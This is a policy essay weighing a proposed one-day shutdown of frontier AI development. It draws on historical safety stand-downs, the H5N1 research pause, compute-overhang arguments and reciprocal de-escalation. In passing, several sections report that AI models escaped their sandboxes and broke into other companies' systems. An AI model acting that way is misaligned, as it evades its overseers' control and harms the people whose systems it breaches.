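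Boeing had commercial reasons to be seen pausing work for safety. On the day it announced the halt, United Airlines said it would consider alternatives for its next order, according to The Columbian's *Boeing plans safety stand down as United reconsiders 737 MAX orders*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had also capped the expansion of 737 production, so Boeing couldn't stop for a day and then speed up.

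*Boeing promises to work with employees to correct quality lapses* (Koenig, 2024) reports that by March the FAA had reviewed 89 aspects of production at the Renton factory and found that Boeing failed 33 of them. This suggests that a day of discussion left a lot undone, but it doesn't prove that the stand-down failed, because there is no earlier score to compare it with. The FAA's review also produced a count of failures that an outsider could later check again, which the stand-down did not, at least in public.

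### Los Alamos, where the halt lasted up to ten months

The best-documented stand-down is probably the one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which looks after part of the US nuclear arsenal. In July 2004 two classified computer disks went missing there, and a week later a laser partly blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. According to laboratory officials, staff in both cases had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. On 16 July the director suspended everything except critical work. The account that follows comes from *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress.

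Managers and officials from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), its federal overseer, sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities. They rated 341 as low-risk, 25 as moderately hazardous and 18 as the most hazardous. Low-risk activities could resume once supervisors had met every employee individually and the employees had finished the required reading and training. For the rest, staff assessed their own activity, a board of senior managers and federal officials reviewed the assessment, and the laboratory's director and the head of NNSA's local office both had to approve the restart. The most hazardous activities also needed another independent review.

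Almost all the low-risk work resumed within about a month. Moderately hazardous work resumed between late August and November, and the most hazardous work between October and February. Some critical experiments had continued throughout under special supervision, and the last of these didn't get full approval until May 2005.

The self-assessments turned up 430 problems that staff had to fix before restarting and another 3,047 that could wait. The laboratory also destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the other 20,000 into 20 guarded libraries. These results are much more concrete than those the Air Force or Boeing reported from a single day.

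They were expensive. Los Alamos put the cost at $121 million, and NNSA at up to $370 million. GAO considered neither figure accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how much time people actually spent on the stand-down. When NNSA later asked for the missing records, the laboratory replied that reconstructing them would take more than 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million. (A company planning an AI shutdown could avoid this by creating a separate accounting code the day before.)

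The halt disrupted work outside Los Alamos too. Another laboratory could not build 300 weapon components because Los Alamos had stopped making one of the parts. Los Alamos also cancelled a training course for international nuclear inspectors, some of whom went into the field without it. Most delayed programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005.

People kept getting hurt at Los Alamos even after months of reviews. The laboratory reported at least three more serious incidents in which staff ignored procedures. In one, two employees inhaled acid fumes, and one of them did not tell management for seven weeks despite having been in hospital. Laboratory officials told GAO that staff knew the rules well enough but had long thought them too cumbersome and not really necessary, and the reviews had evidently not changed everyone's mind.

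A narrower halt in the same month cost far less. On 23 July the deputy secretary of energy told the department's other sites to stop classified work that used removable disks and drives until they had counted and secured them all. The sites reported total costs of $13.2 million, though mostly as estimates that nobody could verify. This halt had a clear end point, which was a complete inventory at each site.

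### The flu researchers' 60 days

In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. On 20 December the US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that might let others copy the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). A month later, 39 leading flu researchers signed a letter announcing that they would stop such experiments for 60 days, according to Asian Scientist's *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days* (2012).

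The pause covered only experiments likely to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, and work with live viruses that already spread between ferrets, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). The researchers wanted to give governments and organisations time to discuss the risks, and proposed an international forum. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board that had advised the government on the two papers, praised the pause but thought it "overambitious" to expect an international plan in 60 days, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

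The pause in research on avian flu transmission lasted about a year. In the letter that ended it, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, the researchers said the pause had largely met its aims. They thought the work should be done in biosafety level 3 laboratories with considerable extra precautions, and accepted that some countries, such as Canada, might require level 4, the highest. They admitted that the research carried risks but argued that its benefits were greater, since a virus that spreads between mammals could also arise in nature.

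That last argument would have been just as good on the first day of the pause. The year allowed time for a public discussion and for countries to consider their safety conditions. The researchers extended the pause when 60 days proved too short, although they wanted to get back to work, and this counts in favour of voluntary halts. But they also declared the aims met themselves, when it was their own experiments that had stopped.

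Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, names only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, a moratorium from 1974 to 1976 on some kinds of research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The main difference between the two pauses is that the molecular biologists stopped near the beginning of a new technology and discussed safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975, while the flu researchers stopped after the two most disputed studies were finished.

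### What the more useful halts had in common

| Halt | Known hazard | Who could delay the restart | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 2018 | Rising accident rate, several causes | Not given | Findings sent to commanders, some changes to staffing |
| Army, 2023 | Fatal accidents with no visible pattern | Not given | Feedback to senior leaders |
| Boeing, 2024 | Loose bolts, lost door plug | Not given | Similar days at other sites |
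| Los Alamos, 2004 | Missing disks, ignored procedures | The director and a federal official | 3,047 problems to fix after the restart |
| H5N1 research, 2012 | Altered viruses that spread between mammals | The researchers | Stricter laboratory conditions |
| One-day AI shutdown | None required | Each company, but only for itself | None specified |

Authority over the restart seems to matter more than an agenda, since all of these halts had an agenda, or at least a stated purpose, and some still achieved more than others. At Los Alamos, staff had a strong reason to fix the 430 urgent problems, because they could not go back to their experiments until they did. When a halt ends at a set hour, people can list the same problems and return to work without fixing them. Five halts are too few to be sure, and Los Alamos also had far more time than most of the others.

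A known hazard helps a safety halt because people know what to look for. The one-day shutdown starts on a set date, whether or not a hazard has been identified, but by late 2026 the AI companies had an obvious one to work on, because models had repeatedly escaped their sandboxes. The companies could devote the day to those sandboxes and prepare an agenda like the 24-hour timetable given earlier.

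Follow-up is the easiest feature to add. Each company could publish how many faults it found during the shutdown and how many were still open 90 days later. A company could avoid an embarrassing total by not looking very hard, but an embedded evaluator could check its list of faults.

### Where AI companies differ

Most of these organisations had no competitor that could take their customers during the halt. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Yet Boeing also stopped production for a day in 2024 without asking Airbus to join. A company loses little enough in one day that competition need not prevent such a short halt, even if it prevents longer ones.

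Competition may be a bigger obstacle to learning. The Air Force could collect findings from every wing and share them with the others, but an AI company that discovers an embarrassing weakness during a shutdown might tell nobody. Its rivals would then leave the same weakness unfixed in their own systems.

Aviation stand-downs are meant to change what people do, which makes sense because people cause most accidents. Human error played a part in eight of the nine serious Apache accidents in fiscal 2024. Some of the AI incidents of 2026 also began with human mistakes, such as misconfigured tests. A day of checking and frank discussion could help with those, but it would not make a model less likely to try to escape its sandbox.

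Fixes are easier to apply widely in software. The Army has to teach every Apache crew to use the left pedal, while an engineer who corrects a shared sandbox design can protect every job that runs in it. But the Apache will handle the same way next year, while an AI company may have a new model within weeks that escapes the sandbox in a different way.

It would also be harder to tell whether an AI shutdown had worked. The armed forces know how many hours they fly and how many aircraft crash. AI companies have no agreed equivalent of accidents per 100,000 flying hours, and Anthropic took months to notice some of its incidents. If no incidents were reported in the month after a shutdown, the companies could have fixed something, been lucky, or not yet checked their logs.

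## Whether a short pause would itself make AI safer

The direct argument for a pause is that safety work takes time and AI companies aren't giving it enough. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* divides AI development into stages and argues that at each one, developers need enough time to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity, even if AIs do most of the safety work. A pause lets the safety staff catch up. They might find a fault in a model before further training builds on it, or before that model helps design its successor.

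Suppose a company needs 60 days of safety work on each model but allows only 50. A two-week pause would cover the missing ten days, and a one-day pause would cover a tenth of them. If AI then doubles the speed of everything, the company needs 30 days and has 25. But if 20 of the original 60 days went to things AI can't speed up, such as waiting for cells to grow in a trial, the company still needs 40 days and has 25, so the shortfall grows from 10 days to 15. The doubling in this example matches METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. Zvi notes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration.

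### What a pause of each length needs

A one-day pause makes AI safer only if someone can find and repair a fault within hours, and wouldn't have done so on a normal working day. The second condition is harder to meet, because most tests that fit into a day can run while training continues.

The best day for a halt is probably between the end of a model's training and its first use inside the company, but a date shared by all companies would rarely fall then. If seven companies each finished a new model every 60 days, at unrelated times, a given date would have about an 11% chance of suiting at least one of them.

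In two weeks, people can read the worrying transcripts and rebuild part of a system. This won't make much difference unless they address the dangerous flaws, including any they don't already know about. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August 2026 and didn't manage this, as its search for weaknesses in September showed.

Six months is long enough for human trials, outside reviews and serious work on protecting model weights, but developers would need a research plan that produces results in that time, and rivals must not use the six months to build something worse. If Lifland is right that aligning superintelligent AI will take many years, a six-month pause could fix many smaller problems but leave that one unsolved.

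### Compute overhang

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous. The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter calling for one.

One reason was compute overhang, the computing power that builds up while developers aren't allowed to use it for training. Chipmakers keep delivering better chips during a pause. When the pause ends, developers use them all at once, and progress that would have come in small steps comes in one large one. Small steps are safer because people can find and correct mistakes in a weaker model before they build a stronger one.

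Companies can't save up computing time during a pause, and when they restart they have no more chips than they would have had on that date anyway. The worry is therefore about the size of the step after the pause, which depends on how fast chips improve and how many more of them the companies install. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, used the rate from 2006 to 2021, when performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* quotes the passage. The last column of the table is instead based on a company's total computing power doubling every year.

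| Length of pause | Growth from better chips alone | Growth if total computing power doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| 14 days | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 6 months | 15% | 41% |
| 10 years | 16 times | about 1,000 times |

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy called for new tests whenever a model's effective computing power grew fourfold, which would take two years if computing power doubled every year. A six-month pause would cover a quarter of that time and a one-day pause about a seven-hundredth, so the overhang of computing power built up in one day is far too small to matter.

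The effect of a long pause depends heavily on whether chip deliveries continue. If they stopped along with training, developers would not build up a stockpile of chips. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international halt, wants to pause the relevant hardware improvements too, but chips have so many other uses that agreement on this would be much harder to reach. A simpler remedy is to limit how fast developers may scale up after the pause.

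Slowing down without stopping can also create an overhang. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. In the paper's example, a company cuts this share from 64% to 19% and uses most of the freed chips to serve customers. If the cap ended suddenly, the company could immediately more than triple its research computing without buying more chips.

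In 2023 Astral Codex Ten expected a pause to slow algorithmic progress only very slightly, because researchers would still have their ideas and their smaller experiments. That argument is weaker now that AI does much of the research. A halt that covers AI-run research would slow work on algorithms as well as training, so developers would have fewer new methods to use on the new chips when they restarted.

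### Safety research without new models

Belrose also argued in 2023 that a pause would damage safety research, because researchers would have no newer models to study. Before large language models, safety research was mostly theoretical. She thought this work was wrong in many ways and left behind ideas that still confuse the field. According to Astral Codex Ten, Daniel Filan objected that the philosopher Nick Bostrom got some things right in that period, and even described something like the direction of today's research.

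A badly designed pause could take running models away from safety researchers, but the one-day shutdown includes an exemption that prevents this. A pause could also make researchers wait longer for the next, more capable model. No exemption would prevent that delay, but a one-day shutdown would add at most a day.

In 2023, GPT-4 was the strongest model and Belrose could point to how well language models had learned to behave. Models have since escaped from sandboxes and broken into other companies' systems, so researchers can now study plenty of dangerous behaviour without training anything new. In a way this also supports Belrose, because nobody would have seen this behaviour in 2026 if development had stopped at GPT-4, and researchers might have spent three years preparing for different problems.

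The exemption works only if people can tell safety work from capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) admit that the boundary is too fuzzy to define exactly. They would rather stop some harmless work than allow capabilities research, and they ignore anything that needs little computing power. Larsen and Dean are similarly strict, counting work as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer.

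These rules would stop some useful safety work, such as teaching a model to follow its instructions over a long session. Losing that work for six months could be serious, but in a one-day shutdown a company can stop every doubtful job and lose only a day of work on each. The line between the two kinds of work is therefore easier to draw in a short pause, because mistakes do little harm.

### When careful companies stop and others don't

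The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to observe a voluntary pause, which gives the others time to catch up. Critics also raised this objection in the 2023 debate, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has since developed it into an argument against asking companies to stop unilaterally.

He wants a global pause but doesn't expect one. He thinks a company that stops alone may make a global pause slightly more likely, but that if the pause never comes, the race will continue without the most careful company. Zvi, who sets out this argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people who are building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. The disagreement depends on how likely a global pause is and how much a careful company can achieve while everyone is racing.

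A comment on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay illustrates the trade-off. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if the careful company builds it first and a 60% chance if a rival does. A six-month pause that made a rival 50 percentage points more likely to finish first would lower the overall chance of success by 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, so the safety work done during the pause would have to raise it by at least 10 points to compensate. For a one-day pause that made a rival one point more likely to finish first, the safety work would have to raise it by only 0.2 points. These probabilities are guesses, and anyone who thinks the companies are equally careless would expect no loss from a rival finishing first.

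How much a pause would matter competitively depends on how far ahead the pausing companies are. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all the American companies paused for six months, they would lose between half and all of a lead that size. A two-week pause would use up 4% to 8% of it, and a one-day pause about half a percent at most. A six-month pause is probably longer than one American company's lead over another.

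The figures for China assume that Chinese companies would maintain their speed even if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk compares these companies to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind the leader, because they copy American models and methods. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with worse algorithms to steal.

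The United States would also keep its chips during a pause. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that having about nine times as much AI computing power as China is a bigger advantage than a few months of research. As AI does more of the research, companies with more chips can run more AI researchers, so American companies might regain lost ground after a pause.

Parrack discusses several ways this could fail. For example, China might pool its computing power while the American companies can't. If five equal companies shared the American total, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project that used all of China's. Export controls might also fail, or the United States might misjudge its lead and lose it.

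All of these dangers grow with the length of the pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and later resume from a worse position, and prefers to control its speed. A one-day pause would leave the position almost unchanged.

### Work that is only rescheduled

A company that stops one kind of work can do another kind in the meantime and make up much of the lost time. Astral Codex Ten raised this point in 2023, when most people expected the companies to need more than six months of preparation before their next big training run, so a six-month ban on such runs might not have delayed anything.

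AI companies now finish new models more often, so a ban on training would interrupt some work, but they also have more ways to work around it. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about 6% of the delay. If the same ratio held for a single day, a halt to pretraining alone would set them back by an hour or two. The one-day shutdown covers more kinds of work, so it would delay dangerous capabilities by longer than that, but by less than 24 hours if people continued to plan and think.

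The 2023 debate also concentrated on large training runs, which may have been the wrong target. Zvi reads OpenAI's perplexity figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If the figures are sound, most of the company's progress in those years came from post-training and from teaching models to reason. A pause that stopped only larger pretraining runs would not have prevented that progress.

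Limits on all capabilities research are harder to work around than a ban on one stage of training, because they also cover the small experiments that a company would otherwise turn to. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress by AI that improves itself) by about a year. The cap would have to last, though, because a one-day cap would be a weaker version of the one-day shutdown.

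A pause can make a company's AI work safer even if the company later makes up all the lost time. A pause meant to fix a sandbox before the next run succeeds if the repair is finished before that run starts. But if the purpose is to give society more time, success depends on how much the pause delays dangerous AI.

### Benefits that arrive later

Delay does harm even if nobody else gets ahead. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist hoping to find better treatments for major diseases, now thinks AI will be the most effective way to speed up that work. He also expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. A pause would delay both the treatments and the defences.

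80,000 Hours answers that people could keep using existing models during a halt to new development, and that these models could still transform science and medicine. The reply is good for the near future, because businesses and researchers are far from exhausting what current models can do. It is weaker for diseases that only a more capable model could help cure.

Suppose AI leads to a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a day, and a one-day shutdown delays it by a full day, so 1,000 more people die. Counting only people alive today, the shutdown would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 8 million to make up for those deaths, and a six-month delay by about 1 in 44,000. Nobody can measure changes that small, so the calculation can't show that a pause is worthwhile. But it does explain why people who think extinction is a real possibility see the harm from delay as small,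 and worry much more about a pause that accidentally raises the risk.

In 2023, Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. He also thought that without AI, the next century was more than 50% likely to end in disaster or severe decline, perhaps through an engineered disease. He therefore opposed a permanent ban but thought that short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot.

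### How pause advocates think a pause could fail

PauseAI publishes a list of ways a pause could go wrong, with its replies. It rejects a fixed six-month pause and wants one with no set length. Most of the failures it lists would hardly matter in a one-day shutdown, but pausing for too short a time would.

| How a pause could fail | PauseAI's reply | In a one-day shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| It is too short | Restart only with broad agreement that developers can build frontier AI safely | Too short for most repairs |
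| It lasts too long, and AI becomes taboo | State the restart conditions clearly | The clock ends it |
| One country stops alone | A treaty, with sanctions and in extreme cases force | That country loses a day |
| Development goes underground | Track chip sales and large data centres | Little reason to bother |
| Less careful companies catch up | Continue until developers can prove AI safe | Too short to catch up |
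| Politicians adopt a worse version | Communicate the proposal clearly and consistently | Less likely if companies set the terms |
| It comes too late | Pause now | Moves the danger back by a day at most |

PauseAI considers the last of these the most likely failure. To address several of the others, it proposes a demanding condition for restarting development. That condition makes an endless pause more likely, because nobody knows how to prove that a general AI model is safe. The group's limits are also dated, since they cover models more capable than GPT-4, which by 2026 include ordinary commercial products.

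*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records how one supporter of a pause became more doubtful. In the conversation it reproduces, the researcher antra says that power-seekers would gain enormously by breaking the rules, and that secret AI is useful in a way that secret weapons are not. Antra also thinks that politicians would make a pause virtually impossible to end, and that treating AIs as a threat might turn them against people. The author still thinks a slowdown could work with careful planning. These objections concern years of regulation, and only the warning about planning applies much to a voluntary one-day halt.

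### Stopping on a date or on a test result

Many people would rather wait for evidence before pausing, because a pause's usefulness depends on its timing. Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause" that begins just before AI becomes dangerous and ends just before the next developer would catch up. Researchers would then have the most capable models to study. A conditional pause is also easier to support, because a company gives up nothing until a test fails. Even Amodei, who opposes a general pause, wants the law to allow conditional blocks.

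The surgical pause depends on when AI is about to become dangerous and how large the lead is, and nobody knows either well. In 2023 Alexander used a two-year lead over China as his example. On Amodei's figures, the pause could now last no more than 6 to 12 months. An American company that stopped alone would have a few months at most.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to relying on such conditions. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Someone could also steal a dangerous model before its developer released it. If bad results stop a company's work, the company has a reason to avoid the tests most likely to produce them.

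He also thinks that nobody yet knows how to show that a highly capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and they might approve dangerous work. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI released Astra despite the testers' inconclusive verdict, which supports his view.

An unclear result like that is probably the hardest case for any conditional pause. A pause that starts only if a test proves danger will rarely start, while one that applies until a test proves safety could start at once and last for years. Westover believes that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach are already enough evidence that development at full speed isn't safe. He would prefer limits that don't depend on a test, such as barring companies from using models from the last six months for AI research.

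The think tank IFP also finds it unclear how much automated research will speed up AI and what risks it will bring, but it thinks governments should start preparing. Companies' preparation could include combining the two kinds of pause: they could stop on an agreed date and restart each kind of work only after it passed a specified check, such as a test of whether its sandbox can reach the internet. A check that narrow would be hard to argue about, and many jobs could pass it within the day. The rest would stay off until someone fixed them, so the company would have to accept that those jobs might be halted for more than a day.

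## Whether a symbolic shutdown would make a longer pause easier

A day is too short to fix most safety problems, but a one-day shutdown could still be useful if it made a longer pause more likely. It might give companies practice in stopping, or persuade others that they are serious about pausing. It could also backfire if companies used the day to claim they had done their part, or if a pointless halt put people off the idea of pausing.

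### Practising a stop

Many people say they would support a pause in AI development later, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. Advocates of pausing now reply that most things are easier the second time, and that nobody should attempt the most important pause in history without having tried one before. They also think many people don't support a pause because they believe it is impossible, so seeing one would change their minds.

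Those advocates want a much longer pause, but the point about practice also applies to a single day. Each company would learn who can order all the work to stop, how long its lawyers and engineers take to agree, and which jobs nobody had listed. It could learn most of this by halting its own work for a few hours. But companies would need a joint halt to learn whether rivals comply, whether they accept each other's evidence, and what they do if one of them stops three hours late.

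The trial would provide little evidence of whether the companies could hold out for months, because on the first day nobody has lost a customer or a star researcher to a rival that kept going. It also has no restart condition, so the companies wouldn't practise deciding what may safely restart, which took up most of their pauses in 2026. With little extra effort, each company could add this by keeping one job off until an outside evaluator approves it.

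Sceptics of the practice argument cite Covid. Governments closed schools and businesses in 2020, which should have prepared them for the next pandemic, but the closures became unpopular and opponents have since had years to organise. On this view, a first attempt helps only if people agree afterwards that it was fair and worthwhile. Defenders of an early pause answer that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while most people wouldn't notice a halt in AI research. They add that governments also learned during the pandemic how to develop and distribute vaccines quickly.

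Both sides have a point, and the comparison helps in choosing between versions of the shutdown. If the chatbots stay on, the public has little to resent. If they go off, the day is more like a very small lockdown, and people who lost work because of it may remember that when someone proposes a longer pause.

A badly designed first pause could also discredit the idea among politicians. If the danger seemed low at the time, or if Chinese companies gained ground, opponents could say that pausing had been tried and achieved nothing. One participant in the debate sees about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely. A one-day shutdown would lose almost no ground to China, but opponents could easily say, perhaps correctly, that it achieved nothing.

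Governments may not need practice. The export controls of 2026 took two of Anthropic's models offline without a rehearsal, and in an emergency the US government could probably order the largest American laboratories to stop training within days. But those controls restricted access to finished models, which is simpler than stopping research. An agreement with China would take much longer in any case, because each side would need to trust the other's inspections.

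### What joining would reveal

An action is a convincing signal of sincerity if an insincere person would find it too expensive. Suppose being believed is worth *R* to a company, and the signal costs *c* to a company that really wants a longer pause and *C* to one that doesn't. The signal separates the two if

*c* < *R* < *C*.

In a long pause, *C* is much larger than *c*, because a company that fears its own technology sees some benefit in the delay, while a company that doesn't sees only lost progress. In a one-day pause, both costs are small and nearly equal. By the earlier estimate, leaving 200,000 chips idle for a day costs about $12 million. A company that never intended to pause again might pay that for the good publicity.

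To see how much an observer could learn, suppose 30% of companies would accept a long pause if their rivals did. The other numbers in the table are also invented. The chance that a company is serious, given that it joins, is

0.3 × *p* / (0.3 × *p* + 0.7 × *q*),

where *p* is the share of serious companies that join and *q* the share of the others.

| Halt | Serious companies that join | Others that join | Chance that a company is serious if it joins | If it refuses |
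|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Six months | 60% | 5% | 84% | 15% |

Joining for a day raises the estimate only from 30% to 34%, while refusing lowers it to 10%. Refusing the one-day halt counts slightly more against a company than refusing the six-month one, because there are many good reasons not to stop for half a year. So a one-day shutdown might be better for identifying companies that won't cooperate than for showing that the others will. A company could still refuse for an innocent reason, such as its lawyers' concerns about competition law.

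The companies could make their participation more convincing, without a longer halt, by letting an outside inspector read their job logs. This would slightly inconvenience an honest company but catch one that was secretly training. Turning off paid services would be expensive for everyone, but it would hurt customers just to show commitment.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a stronger signal than a one-day shutdown would be, especially since the company also moved staff to safety work. But its share price rose on the day of the announcement, perhaps for other reasons. If investors reward a delay, the delay is less convincing as a sacrifice, though it may also be easier for other companies to copy.

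### Small steps that invite a reply

The best case for starting with one day probably comes from the Cold War. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for reducing tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side publicly announces a small concession, says it is part of a plan to reduce tension, and invites the other side to reciprocate. It then makes the concession on schedule, whether or not the other side has reciprocated. If the other side does reciprocate, the next step is a little larger. Each step has to be small enough that the first side could still defend itself if the other took advantage.

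Neither side wants to go first, but starting with a small step gets around this problem because the side that moves first gives up so little. The first step is a weak signal and isn't meant to convince anyone. It is only a beginning, and ten kept promises in a row are harder to dismiss.

The most famous example is from 10 June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. Ten days later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a teleprinter "hotline". On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

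It is hard to say how much Kennedy's announcement contributed. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, they had been negotiating about tests for years, and Khrushchev had already agreed to new talks. The United States also gave up little by making the announcement, since it had finished its latest series of atmospheric tests in November 1962. The treaty still allowed underground testing, and both countries did a great deal of it.

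Other halts to nuclear testing went less well. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped in late 1958, without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the next month set off the largest bomb ever tested. It stopped again in August 1985, this time alone. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after about a year and a half. In these cases, small or informal steps seem to have led to larger ones only when both governments already wanted an agreement. The 1958 halt still gives the practice argument some support, since its collapse didn't prevent a treaty in 1963.

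AI companies have already tried something similar without calling it GRIT. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. According to *Звідусіль лунають заклики сповільнити розвиток ШІ, але наскільки це можливо*, a news report by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, this was the only real step either company had taken by then. Anthropic's next step, the six-week delay in November, required a much larger sacrifice, and OpenAI announced no delay of its own in reply. Two steps are very little evidence, but they fit Osgood's idea that early steps should require little sacrifice.

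The online post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes slowing frontier AI releases in small steps. Companies would agree on a minimum time between releases, starting at perhaps two weeks and increasing by two weeks after each release, up to a maximum of, say, 12 weeks. They would use the extra time for outside testing. If one company broke the agreement, the others could shorten their intervals again to avoid falling behind.

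The post puts the current pace at a release every four to six weeks. Starting from four weeks, the next gaps would be 6, 8, 10 and 12 weeks, so a company would release four models rather than nine in 36 weeks. Anyone could check whether companies comply, because release dates are public. The post also argues that Chinese companies would lose little, since a few weeks is small compared with how far behind they already are, and it notes that the Soviet Union accepted limits on missiles when it was slightly behind. The schedule's weakness is that it covers only public releases. A company could keep training and using its models internally, where most of the incidents of 2026 happened.

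The one-day shutdown as proposed isn't really an Osgood step, because it needs all the leading companies to agree beforehand and nothing follows it. A better version would have one company stop for a day, let an inspector confirm it, and invite the others to do the same within three months. If they did, a longer halt would follow. This could still be too slow. If the halt doubled in length every quarter, it would take a year and a half to go from one day to 64, and some AI researchers expect models to do most AI research before then.

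### Publicity, excuses and permanent brakes

Some critics would dismiss a one-day shutdown as publicity, as they already do with actions that demand more of AI companies. In September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, the entrepreneur Brian Roemmele described it as a story for Anthropic's stock-market listing, according to 24 Канал. Some investors accused the company of wanting regulation that would protect its lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, told AI companies to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic, and the report notes that they could face huge liability if their models caused a major cyberattack.

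The critics' objection about publicity has some support in the numbers. Anthropic was worth $1.7 trillion after its first day of trading, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. A 0.001% rise in its share price would be worth $17 million to its shareholders, more than the estimated cost of the idle chips. But a company can do something useful for selfish reasons, such as fixing a sandbox because it fears liability. The objection is serious only if the day replaces something better or nobody checks how the companies used it.

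A worse problem is that a company could use the day as an excuse not to do more. Two companies have already used pauses in roughly this way. When Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI pointed to its own September pause instead of announcing another, and Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay of Muse while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down. Both pauses were real, and neither statement proves that the company would otherwise have done more. But if a company can answer calls for a slowdown by pointing to an 11-day halt, it can probably do the same with a one-day halt.

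Some evidence from climate policy also suggests that small measures can weaken support for large ones. In experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann and colleagues found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a "nudge", which enrolled households in green energy by default. The nudge seems to have given them hope that the problem could be solved without much cost. Telling people how little the nudge would achieve removed this effect. The organisers of a one-day shutdown could likewise say that 24 hours won't make AI safe, although companies that wanted good publicity might object.

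Opponents of any pause worry that it would never end. One expects campaigners to demand access to the laboratories first, then a halt to development, and finally a permanent ban. Opponents also compare AI to nuclear power, where they believe regulators keep refusing new power stations because they are blamed for every accident but never for the stations that go unbuilt. The example is disputed, because high construction costs also held nuclear power back, and countries such as China have kept building reactors.

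A voluntary 24-hour halt creates no regulator, so this objection applies mainly to what might follow it. Supporters can't dismiss that as far-fetched while also arguing that the first pause makes the next one easier. Both sides predict much the same thing and disagree about whether it would be good. The flu researchers' 60-day pause grew to about a year, but then it ended. The companies could reassure opponents by stating in advance that any further halt needs a new decision.

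### Walkouts, marches and closing a company

Campaigners have used other ways to send a signal in a day. On 20 October 2026, students and activists in about 50 US cities and campuses walked out of classes and workplaces to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that the organiser, Irreplaceable, is a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions and launched that August. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

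The organisers wanted the freeze to last until the public had more say in how AI is used, a share of the economic benefits, and stronger safety protections, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. These conditions go far beyond what a laboratory could achieve by improving its sandboxes. They helped bring together an unusual coalition. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partner groups, including the Women's March, National Nurses United and Food & Water Watch.

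Participants had different reasons for walking out. Students in Florida were mainly concerned about surveillance. In Colorado, participants told Denver7 about exam cheating, jobs and the climate, and one organiser wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. In Boston, the president of the state teachers' association called for "schools, not screens". A one-day halt to training would not address most of these complaints. Local organisers said they wanted more than a one-day protest, according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).

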